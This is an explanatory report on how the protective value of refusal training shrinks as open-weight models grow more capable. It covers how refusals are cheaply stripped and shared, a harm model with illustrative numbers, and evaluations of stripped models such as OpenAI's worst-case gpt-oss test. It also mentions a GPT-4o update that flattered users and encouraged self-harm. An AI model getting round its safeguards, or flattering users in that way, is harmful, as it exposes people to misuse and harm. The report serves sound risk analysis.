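# How the value of removable refusal training changes as open-weight models become more capable

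## What is refusal training, and what happens to it when weights are public?

Refusal training teaches an AI model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Most developers do some of it, whether they keep their models on their own servers or publish them for anyone to download. Refusals are one of several safeguards when a model runs on the developer's servers, but they are almost the only one in a published model, and anyone who downloads it can remove them cheaply. How much that matters depends on what the model can do without them, and published models have quickly become more capable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading published ones.

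### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Whoever holds the weights can run, copy and alter the model. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, keeps the weights private. Users reach the model through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the developer's computers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often loosely call these models "open source", although most of their developers do not publish the training data and training code.

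Developers have good reasons to publish model weights. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and Bengio and colleagues point out that open weights let people without that kind of money study a model, adapt it to a minority language, or run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data elsewhere. But the freedom to alter a model also lets malicious users remove its safeguards.

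### What refusal training changes in a model

Developers train a model in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from trillions of words and word fragments, and it picks up subjects such as chemistry and programming in the process. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterward. In post-training, which includes refusal training, the developer shapes how the model behaves. The National Public Radio report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, May 2026) describes large numbers of workers who instruct models when and how to refuse.

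Refusal training changes how a model responds to certain kinds of requests but leaves in place the knowledge it would need to answer them. Leaving hazardous material out of the pretraining data is a different measure, since the model then never learns it. Tests suggest that a model keeps most of its abilities when its refusals are removed. In September 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), in which its researchers had removed most of the model's refusals. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese trade-press report on the work, the altered copy did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and lost only a few per cent on some tests of cyber skill. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, likewise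 reports that the model still performed most of its normal tasks.

### What a closed provider has besides refusals

Refusals are unreliable even in closed models. Users have used cleverly worded prompts to get chatbots to answer requests they were trained to refuse, and chatbots sometimes refuse harmless questions. Closed providers therefore do not rely on refusals alone. Every request passes through the provider's computers, which gives the provider several more points of control.

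A closed provider can run filters, separate programs that screen requests before the model receives them and answers before the user does. It can also check who its customers are, watch their accounts for patterns of abuse, and act on what it finds. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. A closed provider can also change a model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A closed provider can also withdraw a model altogether. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s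 Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026 in response to Washington's move to block foreign access to it.

Publishing the weights removes the developer's control over all of this. A developer may ship filters alongside an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable because users control what runs on their own machines. The model can run without an internet connection, so the developer has no traffic to monitor and no accounts to ban. The developer can release a corrected version, but users can ignore it. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. OpenAI had no way to reverse that release, and users were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

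A developer can also release a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are public. Websites that host models can delete copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still get the model from someone who saved or re-posted it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) state in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. Their statement has some credibility because Z.ai, which publishes its own models' weights, co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation.

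Anthropic's evaluation of GLM-5.3 gives a rough idea of how much the other layers contribute. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple attacks got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so the comparison needs outside confirmation. The tests were also not quite equivalent, because the 100% figure comes from a copy of GLM-5.3 whose refusals the researchers had removed, which an outsider cannot do to Claude.

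### What it costs to remove refusals

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning, a short further round of training that adapts a model to a new purpose, can undo refusals even when users do not intend it to. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

Removing refusal training has become easier. In May 2026 the Financial Times, in a report that also ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, used a publicly available tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had declined. By the tool author's own count, people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which users had downloaded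 13 million times. He also told the newspaper that he had stripped the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. An independent survey by the security firm 10a Labs, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found that about 89 new stripped models appeared each month before automated removal arrived in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards.

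Removing refusal training costs more for larger models, but still very little. ITmedia reports that removing it from GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost about $4,400. The altered copy refused about 2%, 3% and 12% of requests on three standard sets of harmful prompts.

Copies of models with their refusal training removed are easy to find. Most counts of them come from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and the counts differ because they include different things. CBS News, WXXI News and Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) relied on uploaders' labels. 10a Labs and Lin, Li and colleagues (2025, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*) searched more widely and sorted what they found.

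| Source | Period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | to March 2025 | 11,598 | stripped or "uncensored" models found among more than 700,000 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,360 | repositories tied to refusal removal, of which 3,471 are original models |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | over 6,000 | models under one common label (about 600 in 2024) |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | over 6,500 | models under any of several labels |
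| CBS News | after July 2026 | over 8,000 | search results for one common label |

These figures all have flaws. Two thirds of the 10a Labs total are repackaged versions of other entries, and the firm relied on a single pass by an AI classifier without measuring its error rate. A label on a model page also proves little about how the model behaves. These flaws less easily explain the tenfold rise since 2024 that WXXI News reports for a single label. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model now has a version with its refusal training removed.

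### One stripped copy serves everyone

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to remove them, because someone else has already done it and posted the result. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers by skill, from ordinary users to teams with resources like a developer's. They argue that the links between these groups matter more than any one group, since a skilled team can remove a model's refusals and re-release it for ordinary users to download.

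Lin and colleagues found an average of 15,461 downloads per model stripped of its refusal training, and the tool author's totals give an average of about 3,700. These averages don't measure the number of users, and a few very popular models pull them up. Even so, the $4,400 spent on GLM-5.3, spread over either average, would come to at most a little over a dollar per download.

Taking down a stripped model also doesn't remove the copies others have made. 10a Labs found that others had repackaged each original stripped model 2.4 times on average, usually compressing it to run on ordinary computers. There were roughly 1,800 such copies of one producer's 192 models. When a prolific account disappeared from Hugging Face, copies of the 936 repackaged models it had posted remained available elsewhere. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised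 for offensive cyber use, while other stripped models by the same uploader stayed up.

Tse and colleagues note that running or fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Most stripped models in circulation are smaller, and 41% of those that 10a Labs catalogued have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on a laptop. Users don't always need their own hardware, however, because at least one commercial service already sells access to stripped models by the request.

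### When the loss of refusals matters

*Uplift* is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already had. *Marginal risk is* the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. It can be close to zero for a model that only matches others in circulation, though Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions from successive releases can add up to a large one.

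A *dangerous-capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. The *crossover* is the capability level above which removable refusals no longer keep the remaining risk acceptable. The two levels can differ. A closed model that exceeds a threshold can still be sold with filters and monitoring, but an open-weight model has no such layers. The crossover can also change over time, because it depends on how much risk people will accept and how well defended they are.

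Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once weights are open. That is hard to dispute when someone is determined to remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They write that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so, and they are concerned about the highly motivated few.

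How much protection refusal training offers once weights are public depends on how capable the model is. If a model can do little more than restate what a library or search engine already offers, a copy with its refusals removed gives its user hardly any extra help, and refusals that deter careless and impulsive people may be enough. If a model can guide people through steps that would otherwise have defeated them, a handful of such people could do grave harm. They also have the strongest reason to look for a copy without refusals, and they need to find only one. The share of harm that refusals prevent may therefore shrink as models become more capable, until refusals are nearly useless for a dangerous model.

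The removal tool's creator defends it by arguing that a model is an information system like a search engine. This amounts to claiming that uplift is low, and he may be right about many of the small models in circulation. The claim is much weaker for GLM-5.3, which can build working cyberattacks on its own, according to Fasano and colleagues. In its reply to the Financial Times, Google called the removal of refusals "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and pointed to the safety evaluations it runs before launch rather than to refusals.

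## Why does the share of harm that refusals prevent fall as capability rises?

The share falls when extra capability helps determined misusers proportionally more than casual ones, because refusals rarely stop determined people. A short calculation with illustrative numbers shows how large the effect can be, though nobody has measured most of the real values.

### A simple model of the harm

Divide the people who might misuse an AI model into groups, and give each group four values:

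- *n* is the number of people who would try to use the model for harm.
- *r* is the chance that one of them uses a stripped copy.
- *u* is the uplift, counted here as an addition to the chance of success. An uplift of 0.01 adds one percentage point.
- *h* is the harm that each success does.

Anyone with a stripped copy gets the full uplift. Everyone else meets refusals and, in this simplified picture, gets no uplift at all. For each group:

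harm prevented = n × (1 − r) × u × h

harm remaining = n × r × u × h

Adding up the groups gives the totals. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar structure. It multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then adjusts the result for how the developer releases the model. Public API access counts as 1, vetted access counts as less than 1, and open weights can count as more than 1 because users can remove the safeguards and build the model into automated tools.

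Suppose there are 10,000 casual misusers, each with a 10% chance of using a copy of the model with its refusal training removed, and 10 determined misusers, each with a 95% chance. Each success by a casual misuser does 1 unit of harm, and each success by a determined misuser does 100,000.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift, casual group | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Uplift, determined group | 0 | 0.01 |
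| Harm prevented, casual group | 450 | 900 |
| Harm prevented, determined group | 0 | 500 |
| Harm remaining, casual group | 50 | 100 |
| Harm remaining, determined group | 0 | 9,500 |
| **Total prevented** | **450** | **1,400** |
| **Total remaining** | **50** | **9,600** |
| **Share prevented** | **90%** | **13%** |

Refusals prevent about three times as much harm in the strong model as in the weak one, but the remaining harm is 192 times as large. Ten people cause nearly all of that harm, even though the strong model gives each of them only a tenth of the uplift it gives a casual misuser.

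The share of harm that refusals prevent is the average of each group's chance of not using a stripped copy, weighted by the harm the group could do with the model. With these values of r, it always lies between 5% and 90%. The share falls when the determined group's uplift grows by a larger proportion than the casual group's. Higher capability alone does not lower it, because a new model that doubled both groups' uplift would double the total harm and leave the share unchanged.

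A serious attack has several steps that must all succeed, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance at each of three steps and a 1% chance at a fourth, which gives an overall chance of about 0.7%. A model that makes the three easy steps certain raises the overall chance only to 1%, while a model that raises the hardest step to 50% raises it to about 36%. Determined people can often manage the easy steps already, so a model may give them almost no help until it can help with the step that was stopping them. Anterola and colleagues add that some steps can be done in several ways, and that considering only one of them understates the attacker's chances.

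All these figures are averages over possible outcomes. The determined group's 9,500 units reflect a roughly 9% chance that at least one of the ten people succeeds and does 100,000 units of harm or more. In the other 91% of cases, nothing serious happens and the release looks safe. A year without serious harm after a release is therefore weak evidence that refusals are preventing the worst misuse.

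### Finding the crossover

Suppose society will tolerate 1,000 units of remaining harm. If the casual group's uplift is 0.1, that group accounts for 100 units, which leaves 900 for the determined group. The determined group reaches 900 units when its uplift is about 0.00095, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point. With the strong model, its uplift is about ten times this crossover value.

Refusals are still useful at the crossover, where they prevent almost half of the total harm. Without them, the casual group alone would do 1,000 units of harm, which is all that society tolerates. But refusals are no longer enough, because the determined group's harm keeps growing with capability and refusals barely reduce it.

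A developer could try to make stripped copies harder to obtain. Cutting the determined group's r from 0.95 to 0.5 would raise the tolerable uplift from about 0.1 to 0.18 percentage points, but the strong model would still leave 5,100 units of harm. Lowering that to 1,000 through r alone would require reducing the determined group's r to 0.09, slightly below the casual group's.

Reducing what the model can do for determined people helps more. If their uplift from the strong model fell tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, the remaining harm would fall from 9,600 to 1,050, just above the limit. In the formula, a tenfold cut in r would do as much as a tenfold cut in u, but r is hard to reduce by much because a determined person needs only one surviving copy. Uplift may be easier to reduce if the developer can keep the relevant knowledge out of the model.

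### Three points that people often run together

The crossover is the point where refusals stop being sufficient. It does not determine whether a more expensive safeguard is justified or whether the developer should keep the weights private.

A more expensive safeguard is worth adopting when the harm it averts outweighs its drawbacks, including its cost and any loss of useful abilities. Suppose a safeguard cuts the determined group's uplift tenfold and its drawbacks are equivalent to 500 units of harm. It is worth adopting once that group's uplift would otherwise exceed about 0.06 percentage points. That is below the crossover, so the developer should adopt the safeguard while refusals alone would still meet the limit. If the drawbacks are equivalent to 2,000 units, the threshold rises to about 0.23 points. Between the crossover and 0.23 points, the drawbacks outweigh the harm averted, but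 the release would breach the limit without the safeguard, so the developer must either adopt it anyway or withhold the weights.

Withholding the weights becomes necessary when harm would exceed the limit even with the best available safeguards. If those safeguards are refusals plus the tenfold cut, this happens once the determined group's uplift, before the cut, passes about 0.95 percentage points. The strong model's uplift is 1 point, just above that threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly warns that some models might enable acute misuse if released with open weights, even with safeguards.

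| Determined group's uplift without the extra safeguard | What changes in the example |
|---|---|
| about 0.06 points | a safeguard costing 500 units becomes worth its price |
| about 0.1 points | refusals alone stop being sufficient |
| about 0.23 points | a safeguard costing 2,000 units becomes worth its price |
| about 0.95 points | refusals and the tenfold cut together stop being sufficient |

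Refusals can remain worth having at all of these levels. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, illustrates this with a mathematical model of release decisions. He assumes that sophisticated attackers will strip an open-weight model's safeguards, and that the safeguards deter some opportunistic misuse (62% in his baseline) but also reduce the AI model's value to defenders (by 13%). Whether to include them then depends mainly on whether the misuse they deter outweighs the legitimate work they obstruct. Sophisticated attackers don't affect this comparison because they get the same uplift either way.

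The example above leaves out that obstruction, so refusals have no downside in it. When few people would misuse a model, even slight friction can do more harm than it prevents. Commey finds that publishing with minimal restrictions is best when opportunistic misuse is very low, and publishing with default safeguards is best when it is moderate. At higher levels, he favors giving defenders early access before publishing the weights. He finds that keeping control of access is best when misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find a substitute. His input values are also illustrative, so the order of these options is more informative than the exact boundaries between them.

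*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise treats removable safeguards as one layer among several, useful as an addition to the others but insufficient alone. A developer can believe that refusals do some good in every model and still withhold the weights of a highly capable one because refusals would do too little good in that case.

### Who belongs in each group

Real misusers do not divide neatly into casual and determined. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor by what they are able to do with a model's weights:

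- Ordinary users do not modify weights. They rely on existing software and on ways around safeguards that others have published.
- Skilled developers can modify models with public tools and a single multi-processor machine.
- Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build it into larger automated systems.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer.

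This classification mainly helps in estimating r and u. The last two types can remove the refusals from almost any open-weight model themselves, so their r depends on whether they want to. They may also get more out of the same model, because they can retrain it for a task and connect it to other tools. The first type depends on what others have posted. Releasing the model makes it available to all four types, and the developer cannot exclude any of them.

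However, most skilled developers have no wish to hurt anyone, while an ordinary user with a strong motive may search patiently for a copy with the refusal training removed. The determined group in the example could therefore include people from all four types, and estimating its size would require evidence about intent as well as skill.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave such assumptions unstated or base them on little evidence. He proposes describing each kind of attacker before testing a model, using six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time. He compares this to medical researchers setting out their analysis before a trial begins. These descriptions would show which attackers a developer had in mind when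 it judged a release safe, though not how many such attackers exist.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Some of the assumptions matter far more than others. The table changes one value at a time in the strong-model example.

| Change | Harm remaining | Determined group's uplift at the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9,600 | 0.095 points |
| Determined group's r falls to 0.5 | 5,100 | 0.18 points |
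| Casual group's r rises to 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.053 points |
| Determined group is ten times larger | 95,100 | 0.0095 points |
| Determined group's h is ten times smaller | 1,050 | 0.95 points |

#### The chance of using a stripped copy

The example assumes a fixed r for each group, but in practice skilled people share stripped copies, which raises r for everyone. If the casual group's r rose to 0.95, refusals would prevent only 5% of the harm at every level of capability, and the casual group alone would do 950 of the 1,000 units of harm that society tolerates.

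The example also does not account for differences in how much uplift stripped copies provide. Casper and colleagues point to variants that people have trained specifically for malicious tasks, which may provide more uplift than a copy that has only lost its refusals.

More capable AI agents could raise r further. An agent that can write software and operate a computer over many steps might remove another model's refusals for its user, or find and set up a copy whose refusals have already been removed. A lack of technical skill would then stop fewer people from using a model without refusals, though hardware would still be an obstacle to running the largest models.

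#### Whether determined people do most of the harm

The share falls only if the determined group comes to cause most of the harm, which may not happen in every field. In cybercrime, many small attacks could add up to more harm than a few large ones. Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that public API access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, could add $67.9 billion in harm a year. About 73% of that comes from low-skilled attackers who work in high volume, through phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware.

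If refusals stopped 90% of the harm from these attackers and 5% of the rest, as in the example, they would prevent about 67% of the total, compared with 13% in the strong-model case. But about $22 billion a year would remain. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a reference point. That figure comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in California and New York law, although in California it applies to a single incident, not an annual total. Refusals can therefore prevent most of the harm and still leave far more than society is willing to tolerate.

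The 67% is probably too high. Low-skilled criminals are not necessarily casual, and someone who makes a living from phishing has good reason to look for a stripped copy. If their r were as high as the determined group's, refusals would prevent only 5%. The underlying estimates are also weak. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, fitted them to an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, and acknowledge that the large share for low-skilled attackers is a modeling choice.

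#### How many people, and how much harm

An error in n or h changes the crossover by the same factor. For example, the crossover falls tenfold if the determined group has 100 members instead of 10, and rises tenfold if it has only one. A plausible error in either value can therefore shift the crossover more than a large change in how easily people obtain stripped copies.

Researchers can correct their estimates for cyberattacks using crime surveys, breach reports and simulated networks, although the $500 billion figure still has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues decline to give a figure for biological attacks because they conclude that none of the three quantities in their model is observable. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that the modern base rate is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a full attack succeeds, and the number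 of casualties is hypothetical.

Commey's results show how much such uncertainty can affect a decision. He compared the four release policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs, then repeated the comparison with narrower and wider ranges for each input. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of combinations with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, but they suggest that two careful analysts could recommend different policies for the same model because they chose different ranges. The quantities he lists as unmeasured include the number of attackers whom only easy public access would enable and the harm they would do.

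#### What attackers could get elsewhere

The example also ignores substitutes, which lower the marginal risk of a release. In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated attacker has about a 61% chance of obtaining an adequate substitute within a year, so at that point a release adds only about 39% of the uplift it otherwise would. Applying that reduction to the determined group would lower the strong model's remaining harm to about 3,800 units, still well above the limit. Opportunistic users are less likely to have found a substitute, so a release may give them nearly the full uplift.

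#### Whether defense lowers the harm

Better defenses reduce h and can also make attacks fail more often. Cutting the harm from each successful attack by a determined user to a tenth would raise the crossover tenfold, as would cutting the size of the group to a tenth.

Defenses that stop low-skilled attackers would lower the share of harm that refusals prevent, because they would stop many of the same attacks. Anterola and colleagues leave defensive uses of AI out of their main estimate, but they test a case where these cut the harm from low-skilled attackers by 75%. Total harm then falls from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Removing that harm completely would still leave about $18 billion from more skilled attackers. In the calculation above, defenses of this kind would lower the share that refusals prevent from about 67% to 39%, so refusals would look less effective even though total harm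 had fallen.

### Weighing exposure against resilience

Tse and colleagues bring these considerations together without a formula. They assess an open-weight release along four dimensions:

- *Deployment environment* is the setting in which people run the model, including its uses, the local rules and any oversight.
- *Threat source* is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including malicious users, human error and faults in the model itself.
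- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. They give most attention to abilities that would remove an attacker's main obstacle.
- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through stronger computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

Deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when exposure outpaces resilience. In the harm model, deployment environment and threat source mostly affect n and r, enabling capability affects u, and resilience affects h and, to some extent, the chance that an attack succeeds. The match is loose because Tse and colleagues also cover accidents and ask for an overall judgment across the dimensions instead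 of a separate test for each.

They conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They also want developers to judge capability by what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights after further training. Both recommendations follow if r is close to 1 for the people who matter most and the refusals are the only safeguard.

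Releasing a model can improve resilience, because defenders can adapt it and run it on their own systems. Tse and colleagues suggest that thresholds for open-weight models might therefore rise over time. This depends on defenders improving their protections faster than open-weight models become more capable and attackers gain access to them. Because the threshold depends on defenses, a model could be below it in a well-defended country and above it in a poorly defended one. Published weights are available in both, so an assessment based only on defenses in the developer's home country could understate the risk.

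## How do evaluators find out what a model can do without its refusals?

Evaluators remove the refusals themselves and test the altered copy. Some also train the copy to be as good as possible at harmful tasks, since anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. In studies from 2025, the research group FAR.AI compared models of different sizes with and without their refusals, and OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before publishing the weights.

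### Why testing the released model gives only a lower bound

A refusal doesn't show whether a model could have answered the question. For example, in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI removed its refusals and trained it further, the model scored above the roughly 20% that OpenAI estimates experts would score.

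The zero accurately describes what a casual user gets from the released model, but it is almost no help in estimating what a determined person could get. Removing the refusals exposes abilities the model already has, and further training and tools such as web search can add to them. Wallace and colleagues point out that developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Casper and colleagues count tests of modified models among 16 open technical problems in open-weight safety and consider such tests necessary for judging real-world risk.

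This problem affects some tests much less. An evaluator can ask a model to find the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure, which takes some of the same skill as fixing a dangerous one. Models rarely refuse such requests, so the released model's score is close to that of a copy with its refusals removed. Harmless questions are also safer to publish. But evaluators must assume that skill at the harmless task carries over to the harmful one.

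### How the safety gap changes with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, set out to measure what refusals conceal. Their *safety gap* is the difference between the harmful help a model gives as released and what it gives once its refusals are gone. They estimated that help by multiplying two scores:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

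*Accuracy* is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves but cover knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or mount an attack. The researchers recorded the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, so refusing to answer could not lower the score. *Compliance* is the share of openly harmful requests that the model went along with. An AI model wrote these requests (283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks), and another AI system judged the responses.

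The main results cover biology and five Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the refusals barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while copies with the refusals removed complied with up to 95%. The original 70-billion-weight model complied much more often than the other originals.

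Most of the original models therefore scored below 0.05 on the combined measure, whatever their size. If all the stripped copies had complied with 95% of requests, their scores would have ranged from about 0.52 for the smallest model to about 0.81 for the largest. An evaluator who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger with size. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in five Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion weights.

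These figures probably understate how much the larger models added. Random guessing on a four-choice test gets 25% right, so a model with no relevant knowledge that complied with 95% of requests would still score about 0.24. The largest Llama model scored 60 points above chance and the smallest scored 30, which suggests the largest had about twice the knowledge.

Removing refusals sometimes made the models worse at other tasks. One removal method lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. A second method left answer quality about the same. The researchers could not apply the second method to the 405-billion-parameter model on their eight processors, so that model's results come from only one method and a compressed copy.

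Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the scores assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful questions as on harmless ones. If it is less accurate, the measure overstates the danger. The study shows that refusals conceal more knowledge in larger models. It doesn't show that refusals prevent a smaller share of harm in those models, because that depends on who obtains copies with the refusals removed and how much the copies help them.

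Meta and Alibaba released the tested models in 2024. Newer open-weight models can carry out long tasks with tools, which a multiple-choice test does not measure. No one appears to have directly repeated the tests on newer models. The closest later work, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), tests newer families but measures how well their safeguards resist attacks, not what the models can do without them. It reports no general link between size and resistance to attack, though the larger models were less resistant within several families, including Llama and gpt-oss. Dombrowski and colleagues had inferred that refusals improve with size, but they sent the original models plain requests. A model can get better at refusing plain requests and still be easy to trick.

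### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A *worst-case evaluation* removes a model's refusals and strengthens its harmful skills. Wallace and colleagues ran one on gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released the model in August 2025. They wanted to know whether it could do more than existing models, how far extra training could raise its scores, and how easily someone else could get the same increase.

The evaluators assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is more than 200 times what it cost to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3, though the two figures concern different models.

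The researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then made separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

#### Biology

For the biology version, the researchers tried to improve the model's use of web search, its knowledge of biology and its ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. They ran four main tests:

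- The long-form questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release.
- The tacit-knowledge test asks about things that people usually learn from colleagues or hands-on work.
- ProtocolQA asks the model to find and fix serious errors in published laboratory procedures.
- TroubleshootingBench does the same for 52 procedures that scientists wrote from their own work and that are not available online.

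OpenAI published most of the scores as charts, so the table takes the models' scores from PaperNotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a third-party summary of the study that gives them as numbers. The expert scores come from OpenAI. All figures are percentages.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Refusals removed and skills strengthened | Best other open model | o3 without refusals | Experts |
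|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | 0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 63 to 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 42 to 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The numbers are approximate, and one conflicts with OpenAI's own text. Wallace and colleagues write that strengthened gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, while PaperNotes puts it slightly behind. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document released with the models, also puts o3 ahead. Expert scores depend on how they are calculated. On tacit knowledge, a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile scored 63%, while the answers that experts chose most often scored 80%.

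Removing the refusals had a large effect only on the long-form questions, the only ones the released model often refused. Strengthening the model added another nine points. Nearly all the gain on tacit knowledge came from web search. Even the strengthened model remained well below the experts on the two laboratory tests.

The other open models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Strengthened gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but its lead was often small. On the long-form questions, its score was within the margin of error of the other three models' scores. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI. In these, strengthened gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

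#### Cybersecurity

For the cyber version, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for testing. They also tested the model in five simulated networks, where it had to plan an attack and link several steps.

This training achieved little. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and remained three percentage points below o3's. Neither model completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests, so removing its refusals made no difference. Wallace and colleagues attribute the poor results mostly to general weaknesses in long tasks, such as wasting time, misusing tools and giving up too early.

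An attacker can also try again. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source software for flaws on their own computer might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system could expose an intruder.

### How the results supported release

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" level for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even strengthened gpt-oss did not reach "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

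OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little biological capability beyond that of existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract of the version presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) instead wrote that the results led them to believe the net new harm from release was limited.

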